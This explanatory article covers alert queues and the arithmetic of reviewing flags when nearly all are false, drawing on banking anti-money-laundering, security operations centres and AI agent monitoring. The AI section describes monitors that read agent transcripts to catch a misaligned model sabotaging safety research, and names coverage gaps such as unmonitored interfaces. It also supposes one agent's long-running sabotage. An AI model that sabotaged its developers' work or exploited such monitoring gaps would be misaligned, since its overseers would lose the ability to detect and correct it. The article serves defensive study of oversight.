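# Overseeing automated monitors when almost every alert is false

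## How alert queues work in banks, security teams and AI companies

An alert queue is a list of items that an automated system has marked as suspicious and that are awaiting a decision. Banks use these queues to find money laundering, and security teams use them to find break-ins to computer networks. AI companies have begun using them to watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks largely on their own by running code, editing files or moving data. Almost all of these items are harmless. Reviewers try to find the few that are not, and in many cases nobody ever learns whether they succeeded.

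### From activity to action

Alert queues have much the same structure in banks, security teams and AI companies. A monitor is an automated system that scans activity, such as payments, network connections or the steps an agent takes, and marks some of it as suspicious. It compares each item with a set of rules or gives it a score. Each item it marks is called a flag, or alert. The flags then go through triage, a quick first sorting. A junior employee, a software filter or a triage agent may do this. A triage agent is an AI system that reviews flags before a person does or in place of one. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to clear a flag, which means closing it as harmless, or escalate it, which means passing it on for investigation or action. That action might be reporting to the authorities, disconnecting a server or halting an agent.

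Large banks review alerts at three levels, as Redhead (2021) describes in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, a working paper based on 63 interviews. Level 1 removes obvious false alarms. Level 2 checks whether there are grounds for concern, and Level 3 investigates what remains and recommends whether to file a report. The first two teams are the largest. Banks often place them offshore and staff them with new graduates, who have little to consult beyond the bank's own customer records and the internet. Level 3 investigators often come from the police, the military or intelligence, and they have more sources and more time. So the least experienced people, with the least information, presumably make most of the decisions to clear alerts.

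A real case can be lost at any of these steps. In 2013 attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target, which had installed a $1.6 million malware detector some months before. The detector raised an alarm, and Target's security team in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis. The team there took no action (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, *99% False Positives*, 2022).

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

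Any item that passes through a monitor ends up in one of four cells.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a: true positive | b: false positive |
| Not flagged | c: false negative (a miss) | d: true negative |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are truly harmful, which is (a + c) divided by the total. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that a given stage catches, which for the monitor is a / (a + c). End-to-end recall is the share of truly harmful items that pass every stage and are acted on. In the Target attack, end-to-end recall was zero, regardless of the detector's own recall.

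The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags, b / (b + d). Precision is the share of flags that are truly harmful, a / (a + b). People often confuse the two because both seem to measure how often the monitor is wrong, but their denominators are very different. Where harmless items outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one, a monitor can flag well under 1% of the harmless items and still fill its queue almost entirely with them. (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation.) The banking industry adds to the confusion by using "false positive rate" for a different measure. The rate Redhead reports is the share of alerts that investigators judged neither unusual nor suspicious, which doesn't directly measure how much innocent activity the monitor flags.

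Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor sees. The table doesn't include it, because the table counts only items that reached the monitor. If harm were spread evenly over all activity, the monitor would catch a share of it equal to coverage multiplied by recall. An attacker who knows which activity is unmonitored will make the true share lower.

### Banks: millions of reports, tens of millions of alerts

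Anti-money-laundering (AML) law requires American banks to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), which many other countries call suspicious transaction reports, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. According to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 2020), a bank must file a report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. The last ground matters a good deal for the volume of reports because it requires a bank to file when it merely fails to find an innocent explanation.

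FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Thomson Reuters reports that the average community bank files fewer than one a week and the largest institutions file more than 500 a day.

The alert counts behind the reports are older. In the Bank Policy Institute's industry survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs in 2017, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. The share of alerts that led to reports is probably somewhat lower, since some reports start with a worried employee rather than a monitor. This fits well with Redhead's ranges, in which 70–95% of alerts turn out to be false and 2–10% become reports. The two figures need not add up to 100% because investigators can also refer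 a case for a fresh review of the customer. Fewer than one in 20,000 monitored transactions ends in a report.

These averages hide large differences between lines of business. A survey by the accounting firm EY, which Redhead cites, found that 14% of alerts became reports in retail banking, 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. A reviewer of capital-markets alerts would therefore clear an average of 499 for each one that led to a report. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50–60% of the alerts front-office staff raise by hand become reports. This higher rate does not by itself show that staff are better than software at spotting suspicious activity, because employees rule out innocent explanations before raising an alert, and nobody counts the oddities they let pass.

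Few of the reports lead directly to an investigation. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10% were likely to have immediate investigative value, and former senior officials have put immediate use at 1–2%. Among the banks in the 2017 survey that kept such records, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of SARs. These figures don't measure the reports' precision, because investigators seem to use the reports mainly for reference, and one that prompts no call to the bank may still turn up in a case years later. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank's filing, but 88.6% had some such filing on the main subject (a category that includes routine reports of large cash transactions).

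### Security teams: thousands of alerts a day

A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organisation's networks and computers for attacks. The most quoted figure about SOC queues, that 99% of alerts are false, comes from the title of a study by Alahmadi and colleagues, who surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 staff at seven centres. The figure is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. One survey participant gave a matching figure of one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200, which would mean 75% were false. Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. The sample was not random and leaned towards security firms in Europe. The study is good evidence that analysts feel swamped, but it gives rather weak support for any particular false-positive rate.

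In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained 115 million network alerts, covering 2018 to 2022, from the security operations centre at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre averaged about 134,000 alerts a day before December 2020 and 24,000 a day from then on. In the later period, a system that automatically blocked some attackers disposed of 45% of the alerts. About 13,800 a day remained for a team of nine, or about 1,500 per person, which is too many for people to have read one by one.

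The researchers then worked with two of the centre's analysts to sort the 14.4 million alerts of the second period by cause. Failed attacks caused 27% of the alerts, and legitimate activity that happened to match a rule caused 49%. True attacks, meaning those that compromised a system or did damage, caused 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01%. They could not establish a cause for the remaining 24%.

Even the 0.01% figure overstates how often real attacks occurred, because those 1,114 alerts came from just three known successful attacks in about twenty months. A break-in through a misconfigured database set off 1,101 of them, and a second attack produced 12. The third attack, which was the hardest to spot, was an insider using the centre's machines to mine cryptocurrency. It produced a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000. The base rate therefore depends heavily on whether one counts alerts or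 incidents.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks the centre recorded over the whole four years. In some of these, the attacker used a real user's account, so the network traffic looked much like that user's. All of this comes from one research institution with an unusually open network, so the percentages will not apply to a bank or a ministry, but they probably also have only a few real incidents among millions of alerts.

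### AI companies: transcripts that only a monitor reads

AI developers now use agents for internal work, including safety research and training new models. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could exploit that access, for instance to sabotage research into the risks it poses. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitoring meant to address this threat. A separate AI model reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious transcripts for human reviewers, who judge them and decide on a response. The review is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted.

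Ordinary mistakes are a second reason to monitor agents. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. It also reports that the share of agents' tools that let them act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

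Human reviewers normally see only transcripts that the monitor flags, and GovAI points out that later filters can discard some of those too. GovAI found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring, and judged it too little for an outside assessment. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how many flags reach a person or what share of them reviewers escalate, so there is not yet an AI counterpart to the banks' conversion rates.

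OpenAI also runs this kind of monitoring for customers who build agents on its models. According to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system monitors requests to the models concerned when they are made through the Responses API, but it can stop a conversation automatically only if the request preserves context in certain ways. It does not cover requests made through another interface, Chat Completions. The guide also warns that a flag does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed its instructions, and that a harmful action may be complete before the flag appears.

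### What people mean by "false positive"

Three different things go by this name. The first is a faulty rule. A security analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sold "drop tables", presumably fold-down tables. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers use it, so every sale set off the alarm for a database attack. The team could not switch the rule off because they needed it to detect real attacks.

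In other cases the rule works as intended, but the activity that sets it off is permitted. Analysts call this a benign trigger. For example, a tool may correctly report that a machine runs an outdated, vulnerable version of Java when the company already knows this and keeps it because other software depends on it. An agent deleting a folder at its user's request would also be a benign trigger. Most of what the interviewees called false positives were benign triggers, so a figure like 99% is a weaker measure of the detection software's quality than it seems.

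In the third meaning, used mostly in banking, an investigator closes a case because they did not find enough evidence to support a suspicion. Closing the case does not show that the rule was wrong or that the activity was innocent.

These kinds of alert need different responses. Better rules reduce the first kind. Handling benign triggers takes local knowledge, usually recorded as a list of exceptions, but an attacker can use each exception to avoid detection. Cases closed for lack of proof need more information, and counting them as monitor errors can lead a bank to turn off useful rules. Failed attacks fit none of these categories. A team will count them as true alerts if it wants to know who is probing its network, or as noise if it looks only for actual break-ins.

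### Outcomes that nobody learns

In some queues, staff can easily find out whether an alert was correct. Customers call the bank after card fraud, and staff can check a sanctions-list match against the person's details. Money laundering is harder to confirm. One European specialist told Redhead that "launderers don't leave a calling card", and no victim calls the bank to report the crime.

Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not settle the matter either, because the bank typically hears nothing more about it, according to the American Bankers Association. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* explains that reviewers judge the reports mainly on what is visible on the day of filing, such as clear writing and a complete account of who did what. In *Testimony of John Court*, Court (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that even government examiners may not know how investigators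 use the reports. Wider statistics do not fill the gap, since the US government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its law enforcement agencies (GAO, 2024).

A filed report therefore shows that a bank was suspicious, or sometimes only cautious. Court, who speaks for the large banks and wants lighter rules, says that penalties for omissions push banks to over-report. Redhead's interviews with compliance staff suggest the same. Similarly, in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues, some security analysts who work for outside clients pass on doubtful alarms to be on the safe side.

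A cleared alert doesn't prove that the activity was legitimate. A launderer may spread transactions over several banks, each of which can see only its own part. The recorded reasons for clearing an alert may not help much either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center (SOC) real alarms from their own queue and asked for a verdict and a justification. The verdicts were right in 83% of cases, but the employees hardly ever gave a correct justification. The 83% is a rough figure because there were only 12 participants, but the study suggests that an auditor who reads the note on a closed alert learns little about whether the decision was sound.

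Missing outcomes affect some rates more than others. A team can still estimate the false positive rate fairly well, because when nearly all items are harmless and nearly all flags are false, the rate is close to the number of flags divided by the number of items. Precision is harder to estimate, because the team can count only the share of flags that its reviewers escalated, which depends on their caution as well as on the facts. Recall is the hardest, because it requires the number of misses (cell c in the table), and those are among the items that the monitor didn't flag and no reviewer opened.

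## Calculating what a flag is worth

A monitor's precision is the chance that an item it flags is harmful. Precision depends on the base rate, the monitor's recall (the chance that it flags a harmful item) and its false positive rate. Anyone who knows these three numbers can use Bayes' rule to calculate precision before reviewing any flags.

### Bayes' rule in two forms

Suppose a monitor scans N items. Write p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. The monitor flags rpN of the pN harmful items and f(1 − p)N of the (1 − p)N harmless ones. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

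precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The rule is easier to use in odds. Odds compare harmful items with harmless ones instead of with the total, so one harmful item among 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Dividing true flags by false flags gives:

odds that a flag is harmful = p / (1 − p) × r / f

Here p / (1 − p) is the prior odds, meaning the odds that an item is harmful before the monitor scans it. The likelihood ratio, r / f, is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a harmful item than a harmless one. A flag multiplies the odds by that ratio.

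Suppose an AI company's agents produce 10 million transcripts a month, 10 of them harmful, and its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful transcripts. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. So 9 of about 10,009 flags are real, a precision of about 1 in 1,100.

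In odds, the prior is about 1 to a million and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. Their product is 900 to a million, again about 1 to 1,100. The monitor is good, since a flag raises the odds of harm 900-fold, but a reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would still be right 99.9% of the time.

People, including engineers, commit the base-rate fallacy when they interpret a positive result without considering the prior odds. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for attackers who misuse a computer's own legitimate tools. The detector's developers found far more false positives than they had expected, and only later traced the surplus to the base rate.

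### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input of the example at a time, by a factor of ten where that is possible.

| Change | True flags a month | False flags a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Recall 100% | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Recall 9% | 0.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| False positive rate 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 110 |
| False positive rate 1% | 9 | 100,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
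| 100 harmful transcripts | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 harmful transcript | 0.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

Precision is almost proportional to the base rate and almost inversely proportional to the false positive rate. Recall affects it just as strongly, and a tenfold cut in recall, to 9%, lowers precision as much as a tenfold rise in the false positive rate. But recall can't exceed 100%, and few teams would knowingly run a monitor that caught less than half of what it was meant to catch. Raising recall from 50% to 100% only raises precision from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000.

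So catching more of the harmful items does little to improve precision, the share of flags that are real. Precision is therefore a poor guide to recall. If the monitor in the example lost a third of its recall, reviewers would find about 6 real cases a month among 10,000 flags instead of 9, and they could easily attribute the drop to chance.

The near-proportionality ends once true flags make up a sizeable part of the queue. Half of all flags are true when the false positive rate roughly equals the base rate times recall. In the example, that would require a false positive rate of 0.9 in a million, about 1,100 times lower than the monitor's actual rate.

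### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson brought this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and in a longer version published the next year, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson wanted to know how low an intrusion detector's false positive rate must be before most of its alarms are real.

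The calculation assumes a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry for an action on a machine. The calculation also assumes two attempted intrusions a day. Each leaves traces in about ten records, an estimate Axelsson took from an earlier study of intrusions on one type of Unix system. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate 20 times higher than in the transcript example.

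Even with perfect recall, the false positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of alarms are real. With 70% recall, 58% are real at that rate. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson counts ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. A single security officer might be able to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring long before that. A queue can therefore be small enough to read and still contain so few real alarms that people are likely to ignore it.

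In the longer paper, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting the requirement, including the best performer in a large trial sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. But that trial used simulated traffic, and Axelsson left open whether such results would hold in real use.

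Nobody disputes the formula, but Axelsson called its inputs subjective. Two attempts a day may be too few for a machine exposed to the internet, but would be far too many if only successful attacks counted. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied recorded 11 successful attacks in four years, so a team that cares only about break-ins faces a much stricter requirement than Axelsson's. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records while intrusions probably don't increase at the same pace. If the agents in the transcript example doubled their output and did no more harm, false flags would double and precision would halve.

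### What counts as one item

The most serious objection to Axelsson's figure is that it counts records, which are not the same as intrusions and may not be what a detector judges. McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that the right unit is whatever body of data the detector uses to reach one decision. That unit is the packet (a small chunk of data sent across a network) for a detector that looks for patterns in single packets, and the session for one that follows a whole exchange between two machines. McHugh pointed out that DARPA had set its researchers a false-alarm target of 0.1% without specifying the unit.

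According to McHugh, critics called Axelsson's unit unrealistic. They argued that a detector can first discard traffic that could not contain an attack, so it makes far fewer doubtful decisions and can tolerate a higher false positive rate. McHugh partly agreed. The objection shows that 1 in 100,000 is not a universal requirement, but it doesn't show that filtering makes the detector's flags more reliable. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the harmless items, none of which the detector would have flagged. The base rate among the remaining items is about a hundred times higher, but so is the false positive rate, because the same false alarms now come from a hundredth as many harmless items. Precision doesn't change because the detector still flags the same items.

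A badly chosen unit can produce absurd results. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) took a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour, and applied a false positive percentage of 0.37%. That gives about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher concedes that sessions are less of a problem than packets. No team would have an analyst judge each packet of a harmless download separately, so the figure is better read as an argument against counting packets than as a staffing estimate. People can also mix up units when they retell an example. An O'Reilly explainer puts the 20 intrusive records among 100,000 instead of a million but keeps the base rate of 2 in 100,000, a tenfold error that also affects the precision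 calculation.

### What grouping alerts can repair

Security software now commonly groups related alerts into incidents. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives a reason to treat all alerts about one address as a single item: the analyst mainly wants to know whether the machine is compromised, not which of its connections looked odd.

Grouping doesn't necessarily change precision. Axelsson's events of ten records are a case in point, because 2 intrusive events in 100,000 is the same base rate as 20 records in a million. What matters is whether harmless flags clump together more than harmful ones do:

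odds per group = odds per flag × (average flags per harmless group / average flags per harmful group)

Suppose the 10,000 false flags in the transcript example come from 500 routine jobs that each set off the monitor 20 times. If the 9 true flags come from 9 separate cases, grouping leaves 509 items, of which 1 in 57 is real. If all 9 come from one agent's long-running sabotage, grouping leaves 501 items, of which one is real. Either way, reviewers have about a twentieth as many items to open, though each takes longer to read.

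Grouping can also raise recall if a team counts incidents instead of records. If a detector catches only 30% of intrusive records and an intrusion leaves ten, the detector would catch at least one of them 97% of the time, assuming detections are independent. In practice they are not, since a detector that cannot recognize a technique will probably miss all ten records. A harmless group of ten records also has ten chances to set off a false alarm.

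Grouping shrinks real queues by varying amounts. Microsoft's public GUIDE dataset, described in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), contains over 13 million pieces of evidence in 1.6 million alerts and about a million incidents. Grouping evidence into alerts cuts the count about eightfold, but grouping alerts into incidents cuts it by less than half. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, cite earlier work in which large organisations saw up to 232 incidents a day, after grouping, and never resolved 51% of them. Their remedy at Microsoft is to rank the incidents. Experts agreed with 92.8% of the system's top-ten choices across 1,000 customer organisations, but they were judging which incidents deserved attention first, not which were real attacks, so the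 figure doesn't measure precision in the sense used here.

Grouping doesn't help with an attack that sets off a single alert, like the insider's cryptocurrency mining at the supercomputing centre. It can do harm if the software files that alert under a routine job, because a reviewer may then clear the whole group.

### Why accuracy and ROC curves flatter a monitor

Accuracy is the share of all items that a monitor classifies correctly. The monitor in the example makes 10,000 false flags and one miss in 10 million transcripts, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A monitor that never flagged anything would misclassify only 10 transcripts and score 99.9999%, so a company that judged by accuracy would switch its monitor off.

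Accuracy can hide a drop in recall even when harmful items are fairly common. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) tested a detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When the malicious apps came from Google's app store instead, recall fell from 96% to 85%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

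The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a better and very popular measure. Most monitors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it measures how well the scores separate harmful items from harmless ones. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

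Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the plot is easy to misread when the base rate is very low. The monitor in the example has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.001, which puts it almost on the left-hand edge. Connecting that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.95. A monitor with the same recall and a hundredth of the false positives would appear in almost the same spot, but its precision would be about 1 in 12 instead of 1 in 1,100.

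Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, demonstrated the effect with simulated data. At one point on their ROC curve, where recall was 50%, there were 160 false positives with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, and 1,600 with ten times as many harmless items. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. They also retested software that searches for a type of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 false candidates. One program had a fairly high ROC area of 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054.

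### Precision-recall curves and their critics

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold, so it shows what share of flags will be real at each level of detection. Davis and Goadrich's *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006) is the usual citation for preferring it to an ROC curve when one class is rare. They also proved that if one monitor's curve lies above another's everywhere on either plot, it does on the other plot too. The two plots can therefore rank two monitors differently only when the monitors' curves cross.

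Two recent papers argue that the preference for precision-recall curves has gone too far. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ROC curve describes the classifier, whereas a precision-recall curve describes the classifier on one dataset with one base rate. In the paper's simulation, a single ROC point corresponded to a precision of 0.87 when harmless items outnumbered harmful ones by 9 to 1, and 0.39 at 99 to 1. The paper says no information is hidden in an ROC curve, because anyone can calculate precision from the curve and the base rate. This is correct, and the odds formula does that calculation, but people looking at an ROC curve often don't do it.

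Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the ROC curve only where the false positive rate is low, and their simulations use rates up to 10%. At 10%, the transcript monitor would raise a million false flags a month, so the upper limit would have to be hundreds or thousands of times lower for the measure to be useful.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to using the area under the precision-recall curve to choose between models. They prove that this area rises more when a model fixes mistakes among high-scoring items than among low-scoring ones, while the area under the ROC curve rises equally for every fix. They recommend the ROC area where misses are serious, and the precision-recall area where false positives are serious and only the top of the ranking gets attention. An alert queue for rare, serious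 harm fits both descriptions, so neither area settles the choice between models.

McDermott and colleagues also show that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positives are more common. They studied fairness between groups of people, but the same mathematics should apply to kinds of harm. A company that pooled frequent minor rule-breaking with very rare sabotage, and used this area to choose between monitors, could end up with the one that was better at finding the rule-breaking.

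It is still reasonable to plot the curve for the people who will run the queue, and McDermott and colleagues themselves treat curves as tools of communication. A more practical worry is that the curve may be based on too few real cases. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that a precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate when the sample is small and one class is rare. With 10 harmful transcripts in a test, each one the monitor catches or misses changes recall by ten percentage points.

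The base rate of the test set matters even more. The monitor in the example has a precision of 0.09% in live use, but the same monitor would have a precision of 99.9% if tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts. Arp and colleagues warn about inflated base rates of this kind, and Erbacher cites a test dataset in which 40% of the items were attacks. A precision figure from a test is useful only after someone recalculates it for the base rate in live traffic.

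Expected monthly counts avoid most of these problems. Out of 10 million transcripts a month, the monitor would on average correctly flag 9, miss 1 and falsely flag 10,000, or about 330 a day. These counts need to come with the total number of transcripts, because the number of false alarms depends on the amount of traffic as well as on the detector. McHugh made this complaint about a DARPA trial that reported false alarms per day.

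Using counts also avoids confusion over the term "false alarm rate", which Erbacher found security papers using for several different quantities. For the transcript monitor, it could mean 0.1% (the share of harmless items flagged), 99.9% (the share of flags that are false), 10% (the share of harmful items missed) or about 5% (the average of 0.1% and 10%).

### When the base rate is a guess

The example assumes that 10 transcripts a month are harmful, but a real company would not know the number. It might find 9 true flags, divide by a recall of 90% and conclude that there were 10, but the 90% comes from tests on kinds of harm that somebody had already thought of. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) says that allowing for the base rate may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are, and a team can't get that by counting the attacks it knows about.

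Chance adds a good deal of uncertainty even if recall is known and reviewers never make a mistake. If harmful transcripts occur independently and average 10 a month, the monthly number of true flags will usually be between 4 and 15. If they average one a month, about 41% of months will have no true flags. A month without a true flag is therefore weak evidence of safety, since at 95% confidence it is compatible with an average of up to about 3.3 harmful transcripts a month.

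One true flag in a month is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 a month, which puts precision between 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The supercomputing centre's alerts revealed three successful attacks in about twenty months, which by the same calculation is consistent with a true rate between one every 32 months and one every ten weeks. These ranges are probably too narrow, because real cases tend to cluster. For example, one faulty model could produce hundreds of harmful transcripts in a week after a year with none.

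The number of false flags, by contrast, hardly depends on the base rate. The monitor will raise about 10,000 a month whether 1, 10 or 100 transcripts are harmful, while precision ranges from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 110. The company can therefore predict its review costs quite well, and much better than it can predict how many real cases the reviewers will find. Whether the reviews are worth paying for also depends on how much harm a missed case would do.

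## Setting the threshold and arranging the stages of review

A flag is worth reviewing if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss that the review would avert, exceeds the cost of the review. With q for the chance, L for the loss averted and c for the cost:

review if q × L > c

### What a review has to avert

If each review in the transcript example costs $50, reading all 10,009 flags costs about $500,000 a month. Those flags include 9 true cases, so the cost is about $55,600 per true case. Reading the whole queue is worthwhile if it prevents more than that amount of harm per true case.

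The loss averted is usually smaller than the harm a case does, because reviewers miss some true cases and some damage happens before they look. If they recognise 70% of true cases and can still prevent half of the damage, a case has to do about $159,000 of harm for the reviews to pay for themselves. But catching one case may prevent later ones, and L should include the losses averted that way too.

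The threshold should sit at the point where one more flag is just worth the $50 it costs to review. The average cost per true case is a poor guide to that point. Suppose a lower threshold would raise the monitor's recall from 90% to 95% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The average would rise to about $158,000 per true case, which might still seem acceptable. But the 20,000 extra flags each month would include an average of only half a true case, so finding each additional case would cost $2 million.

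*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) expresses the rule as a threshold on the probability that an alert is real. The threshold is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a miss. If a false positive costs $50 and a miss costs $1 million, a team should review any alert with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being real. This only works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 20,000 of the alerts scored at that threshold are real. Calibration is hard to check because a team would have to review about 200,000 such alerts to find ten real ones.

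The threshold can also vary with the stakes. *FraudFox* (2026) derives a rule for online orders from the order's value, the probability of fraud, the cost of an investigation and the goodwill lost by investigating an honest customer. If goodwill is left out, a 1% chance of fraud on a $10,000 order justifies spending the same amount on an investigation as a 50% chance on a $200 order. A company watching agents could likewise use a lower threshold for agents that can move money or delete data.

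Some developers choose weights for the two error rates instead of dollar costs, which can be confusing because the weight on a rate differs from the weight on a single error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold of a Google DeepMind monitor for cyberattack requests by giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in a million were harmful, a single miss would count 100,000 times as much as a single false positive under these weights, even though they seem to put little emphasis on misses.

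The rule depends on a good estimate of the base rate. With 100 harmful transcripts a month, the company would pay about $5,600 for each true case that reached a reviewer. With one, it would pay about $556,000. A company that puts the loss at $100,000 should read the queue in the first situation but not the second, and it may not know which it is in. A monitor can also leave a company worse off than having no monitor. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* finds that a firm gains from an intrusion detector only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value.

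### More flags than reviewers

If each $50 review takes an hour, reading 10,009 flags a month takes about 67 full-time people. A team of 13 can read only about 2,000, so it should rank the flags by expected loss, or by score if the stakes are similar, and work down from the top.

*Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources* (2021) derives the best fixed threshold for this situation. If inspectors can check a given share of all items, the same share should score above the threshold. If they can review 2,000 of 10 million transcripts, for example, 0.02% of transcripts should score above it.

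The team should also state what it gives up below the cut. Suppose the top 2,000 flags contain 6 of the 9 true ones. Those 6 cost about $16,700 each to reach. The remaining 8,009 flags contain 3 true cases, which would cost about $133,500 each. If a review averts $1 million per true case, the company is accepting $3 million of avoidable losses a month to save $400,000. Its managers might still decide not to hire, but they should see these figures first. (The number of true cases below the cut has to come from sampling, since nobody reads those flags.)

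Timing matters if alerts can expire. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of instant-payment fraud, compared two ways of choosing which payments to send to a limited team of analysts. One used the estimated probability of fraud, and the other sent a fixed share of recent payments, taking those with the highest scores. The fixed-share policy did slightly worse under normal conditions and clearly worse when the simulation halved the analysts' capacity, with a 40% share of losses compared with 31% for the probability policy. More of its alerts expired before anyone read them. It did better only when the scores were too extreme to work as probabilities. Ranking is therefore a reasonable fallback for a badly calibrated monitor, but a team that trusts its monitor's probabilities shouldn't send alerts just to fill a quota during quiet periods.

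### Thresholds set by headcount

An organisation that sets its threshold by risk chooses it based on the losses, then works out how many staff it needs. Many organisations start from the number of staff instead, and the Dutch bank ING is the best documented example. According to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Statement of facts ING* (2018), ING's Dutch business processed about 340 million payments a month in 2017. Between 2010 and 2016, its monitoring system stopped checking for certain signs of money laundering once it had raised a set number of alerts that day, and for several categories the limit was three. ING had based the limits largely on how many alerts its staff could handle, and an internal recommendation referred to settings to "top off the (over)abundance of alerts and thus reduce the workload".

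A cap does less damage if the ranking above it is good, but ING's was poor. It ranked accounts by percentage change, so a jump from €100 to €10,000 came ahead of a jump from €1 million to €99 million. It also looked at each account separately and could miss a customer who spread deposits over several. ING took no samples of what the cap excluded, so it had no way to learn what the cap was costing. It paid €775 million to settle the case, as the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018) records. (U.S. Bank got into trouble for a similar cap.)

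More alerts alone would not have solved ING's problem. One company received about €150 million through its ING account, and the system raised 49 alerts about it from 2010 to 2013. Staff dismissed all of them with almost no investigation. If a bank lowers its threshold without adding capable reviewers, the cases it used to miss may raise alerts that staff then wrongly dismiss.

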